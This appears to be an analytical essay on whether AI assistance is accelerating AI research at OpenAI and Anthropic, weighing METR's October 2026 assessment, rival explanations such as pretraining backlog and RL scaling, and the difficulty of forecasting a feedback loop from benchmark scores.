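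Anthropic published a loss curve a day before METR's note. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but lists drawbacks to using it as a limit on AI development. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, so the change stood out less. The companies used different test data, so their slopes aren't directly comparable.

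### Two years of research arriving at once

LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's loss curve can be explained without assuming that AI helped produce it. By gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, solving its pretraining problems let the company apply all the human research it had saved up and use computing power it had been unable to exploit.

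gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the largest training runs take three or four months. That leaves time for a few overlapping runs, each bigger than the last. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the average rate over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the rate since the break. Based on the two fitted slopes, loss has fallen by an average of about 0.045 a year since GPT-3.5, roughly twice the rate before the break and less than a third of the rate after it. Once OpenAI has used up the backlog, progress should slow towards roughly that average. If AI-assisted research caused the break, there is no reason to expect such a slowdown.

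Anthropic's curve partly supports gw. Anthropic had less catching up to do because its loss had not stalled, and its break is weaker. But its loss does seem to have fallen faster in 2026, which OpenAI's mistakes can't explain. The two causes could also be linked, since AI may have helped OpenAI fix its pretraining. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

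### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that Anthropic is improving its models roughly twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade.

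The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, which includes scores for unreleased models.

| Estimate of progress since October 2025, relative to before | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only errors in the scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval does not account for the choice of which models to include. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit about equally well. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would inflate the ratio.

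METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. By that guess, if progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast.

That share is a judgement, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay counts two of the eleven quoted researchers who named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

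Anthropic's safety policy also separates pace from cause. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's ratio doesn't establish whether the pace requirement is met, because it compares progress with a period that may have been slow.

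### A jump or a steeper slope

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above its predecessors. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives scores, read from Anthropic's chart, of roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 in February and 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. At the old pace, an eight-point gain took about six months.

A single good AI model can make a fitted slope very unreliable. With a break at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's estimate of progress rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the break to Opus 4.6, less than three months later, raises the new slope to 67.4 points a year and the ratio to 4.28, because the line after the break is then fitted to little besides the jump itself.

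Scores from later models can distinguish a one-off jump from a steeper slope. After a jump, scores should stay a fixed distance above the old trend, while under a steeper slope that distance should keep growing. The table lists the distance calculated from the figures above, assuming either one jump in April 2026 or a rise in the slope to 28.8 points a year from late November 2025.

| Date | Points above the old trend, one jump | Points above the old trend, steeper slope |
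|---|---|---|
| Early February 2026 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Early April 2026 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| End of July 2026 | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| End of October 2026 | 5.4 | 12.4 |

A step at Mythos with no other change of pace and a lasting change of slope predicted nearly the same score in April, but their predictions were seven points apart by October. Mowshowitz notes that someone with only the public models could still argue for the step, but the unreleased models made a lasting change of slope more plausible. METR dated each unreleased model from when most Anthropic employees could use it.

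The data don't rule out a jump in addition to a steeper slope. When dprkay allowed for both and assumed that faster progress began ten weeks after Anthropic first had an early version of Mythos Preview, the new slope was 1.69 times the old one. Such a delay makes sense if AI caused the faster progress, because researchers need time to learn to use a better model and then train its successor.

### One speedup per company

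According to Epoch AI, the best models improved by 14 points a year on the public ECI after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that this was really a speedup at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the public scores.

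So each company doubled its pace once, at a different time, and the field as a whole did not double its pace twice. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's speedup, which most people attribute to RL for reasoning. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup should not have the same cause, arriving a year later.

This is a serious challenge to METR's reading. It is consistent with METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025, and with the lower estimate of 1.4 that METR got when it included all developers. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its pace changed, so nostalgebraist's explanation depends on when Anthropic scaled up RL, which outsiders can't date. METR saw Anthropic's data on RL and still attributed most of the speedup by October 2026 to AI.

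RL could also produce either a temporary speedup or a lasting shift to a steeper trend. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that companies were rapidly raising RL compute to the level they used for pretraining. Once the two were similar, the extra growth would end, having moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. nostalgebraist instead finds that OpenAI's progress stayed on its steeper line. Feedback strong enough to sustain itself would produce continued acceleration, which neither path shows.

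### Three links in the loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Whether growth accelerates by itself depends on all three together.

The data say most about the first link. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. METR (2026), in a July note by Thomas Kwa, converts this into research output with a standard economic formula:

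increase in a researcher's output = M^β

Here M is the factor by which the amount of code increased, and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises 2.8-fold. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as before. If half the new code were padding, M would be 4 and output would only double.

Anthropic employees put the effect higher. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. People may overestimate their own speedup, and finishing tasks faster doesn't improve the company's models by the same factor.

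The second link explains much of that difference, because experiments are still limited by computing power. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Engineering is only part of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. If the same relationship held for larger gains, doubling overall progress would require engineers to be roughly six to ten times as fast.

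Davidson thinks the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because progress sped up when research labour grew much faster but compute growth did not accelerate. This argument assumes that AI labour caused most of the speedup, as METR believes. Bottlenecks could still appear as research labour keeps growing.

The data provide the least evidence about the third link, because companies don't publish total research effort. Davidson also points out that a stronger link can offset a weaker one. If progress doubles, AI might have quadrupled research labour, with progress rising as the square root of labour. Or labour might not have changed, and a new method such as RL might have made each unit of effort twice as productive. Capability scores would be the same in both cases, although only the first contains a feedback loop.

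Davidson has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research. He is also moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate even with a fixed amount of compute, though he thinks this "could go either way".

### Discoveries outside the companies

In an August note, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush (METR, 2026) looked for faster progress in public discoveries, with January 2026 as a possible turning point. Discovery counts measure something more practical than benchmark scores do, and they include work that people did with AI's help. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

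Human Progress' *public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply* reproduces METR's findings that discoveries of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical results somewhat, but that optimisations had not accelerated dramatically. The mathematics finding is already out of date, because METR published it before AI began solving famous open problems that autumn.

Optimisation matters most for feedback because a more efficient algorithm may improve the next AI model, while a new security flaw or theorem usually does not. The lack of a clear acceleration in optimisation is mild evidence against a strong feedback loop as of August. The evidence is only mild because AI companies have good reason to keep such discoveries secret, as the note acknowledges.

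### Forecasting a loop that has barely begun

A common way to forecast an index is to collect its past yearly gains, estimate their average and spread, and assume future gains will come from the same distribution. This gives sensible ranges if growth doesn't depend on the level already reached. Feedback makes growth depend on that level, but the effect may at first be too weak to detect in the data.

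Suppose a capability score would rise by 15 points a year without feedback, and AI's help adds to that:

points gained per year = 15 × (1 + ε·2^(x/d))

Here x is the number of points gained since the start, ε is AI's initial contribution, and d is the number of points needed to double that contribution. This is the equation Yakovenko used for population, with 2^(x/d) in place of the number of people. The table gives the yearly gains for invented values.

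| AI's initial contribution | Points for it to double | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Score becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | Never |
| 1% | 20 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 16.0 | After 8.9 years |
| 0.1% | 10 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.6 | After 6.6 years |
| 1% | 10 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 25.8 | After 4.4 years |

In the last row, the gains of the first three years average 16.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The fourth year's gain is about eight standard deviations above that average, so a forecaster who assumed normally distributed gains would consider it practically impossible. A forecaster who assumed a distribution with fatter tails would consider it more likely, but would still attribute it to chance and expect an ordinary year to follow, even though the score is then about five months from reaching infinity.

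Fitting a hyperbola doesn't solve the problem, because the scores are too imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval is about three points wide for o3 and about five for o1-mini. With errors that large, the first three rows look the same for all four years, although one never reaches a singularity and the other two reach it more than two years apart. The large gain in the last row is also ambiguous, because one unusually good model could add eight points to an ordinary year, and Mythos Preview was about five points above the old trend.

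A forecaster can still allow for feedback by treating it as a separate scenario. Putting 20% weight on the last row and 80% on the first gives a 20% chance that the score takes off within five years, even though the first three years of scores show almost no sign of it. The forecaster has to base the 20% on evidence about the three links, because the scores contain too little information to estimate it.

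### Evidence that would identify feedback

The most useful data would be separate records of research inputs, which would show how much of a speedup those inputs can explain. Spending on AI work needs its own record because companies can increase it without any improvement in the models. dprkay notes that spending by heavy users among OpenAI's researchers seems to have doubled in about five weeks in summer 2026, to $7,500 a day each. Spending can't double many more times from that level, so a speedup that depends on rising spending may be temporary.

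Companies could also run experiments. If Anthropic gave a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks early, comparing their results with those of the other teams would measure the first link much better than a poll. The comparison would be less informative about the second link, since all the teams share the same computers. Public contests also provide evidence. METR's *Notes* describes an April 2026 analysis that separated human from AI contributions to a contest for training a small language model as quickly as possible.

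Less direct evidence could come from the price of computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that prices should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. But prices would also rise if more customers wanted to use AI.

Repeating METR's study at other companies would test nostalgebraist's explanation. Each company's pace should change soon after it scales up RL if RL caused the speedups, or after capable coding agents arrive if AI research assistance did. A company that scaled up RL long before or after it had such agents would be especially informative. Companies copy one another's methods and can use one another's models, which will make the two causes harder to separate. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that most of Google DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's models.

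The strongest sign of feedback would be a growth rate that keeps rising after the one-off causes have run out. OpenAI can use its backlog only once, and RL's share of training compute can't exceed 100%. If Anthropic continues at 28.8 points a year, it will gain about 14 points in six months. If its pace doubles again, it will gain about 29, a difference far larger than the errors in the scores. If its pace rises by only a fifth, it will gain three extra points, and the change could take years to confirm. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning models already score close to the maximum. Without new, harder tests, a real acceleration could look like a slowdown.
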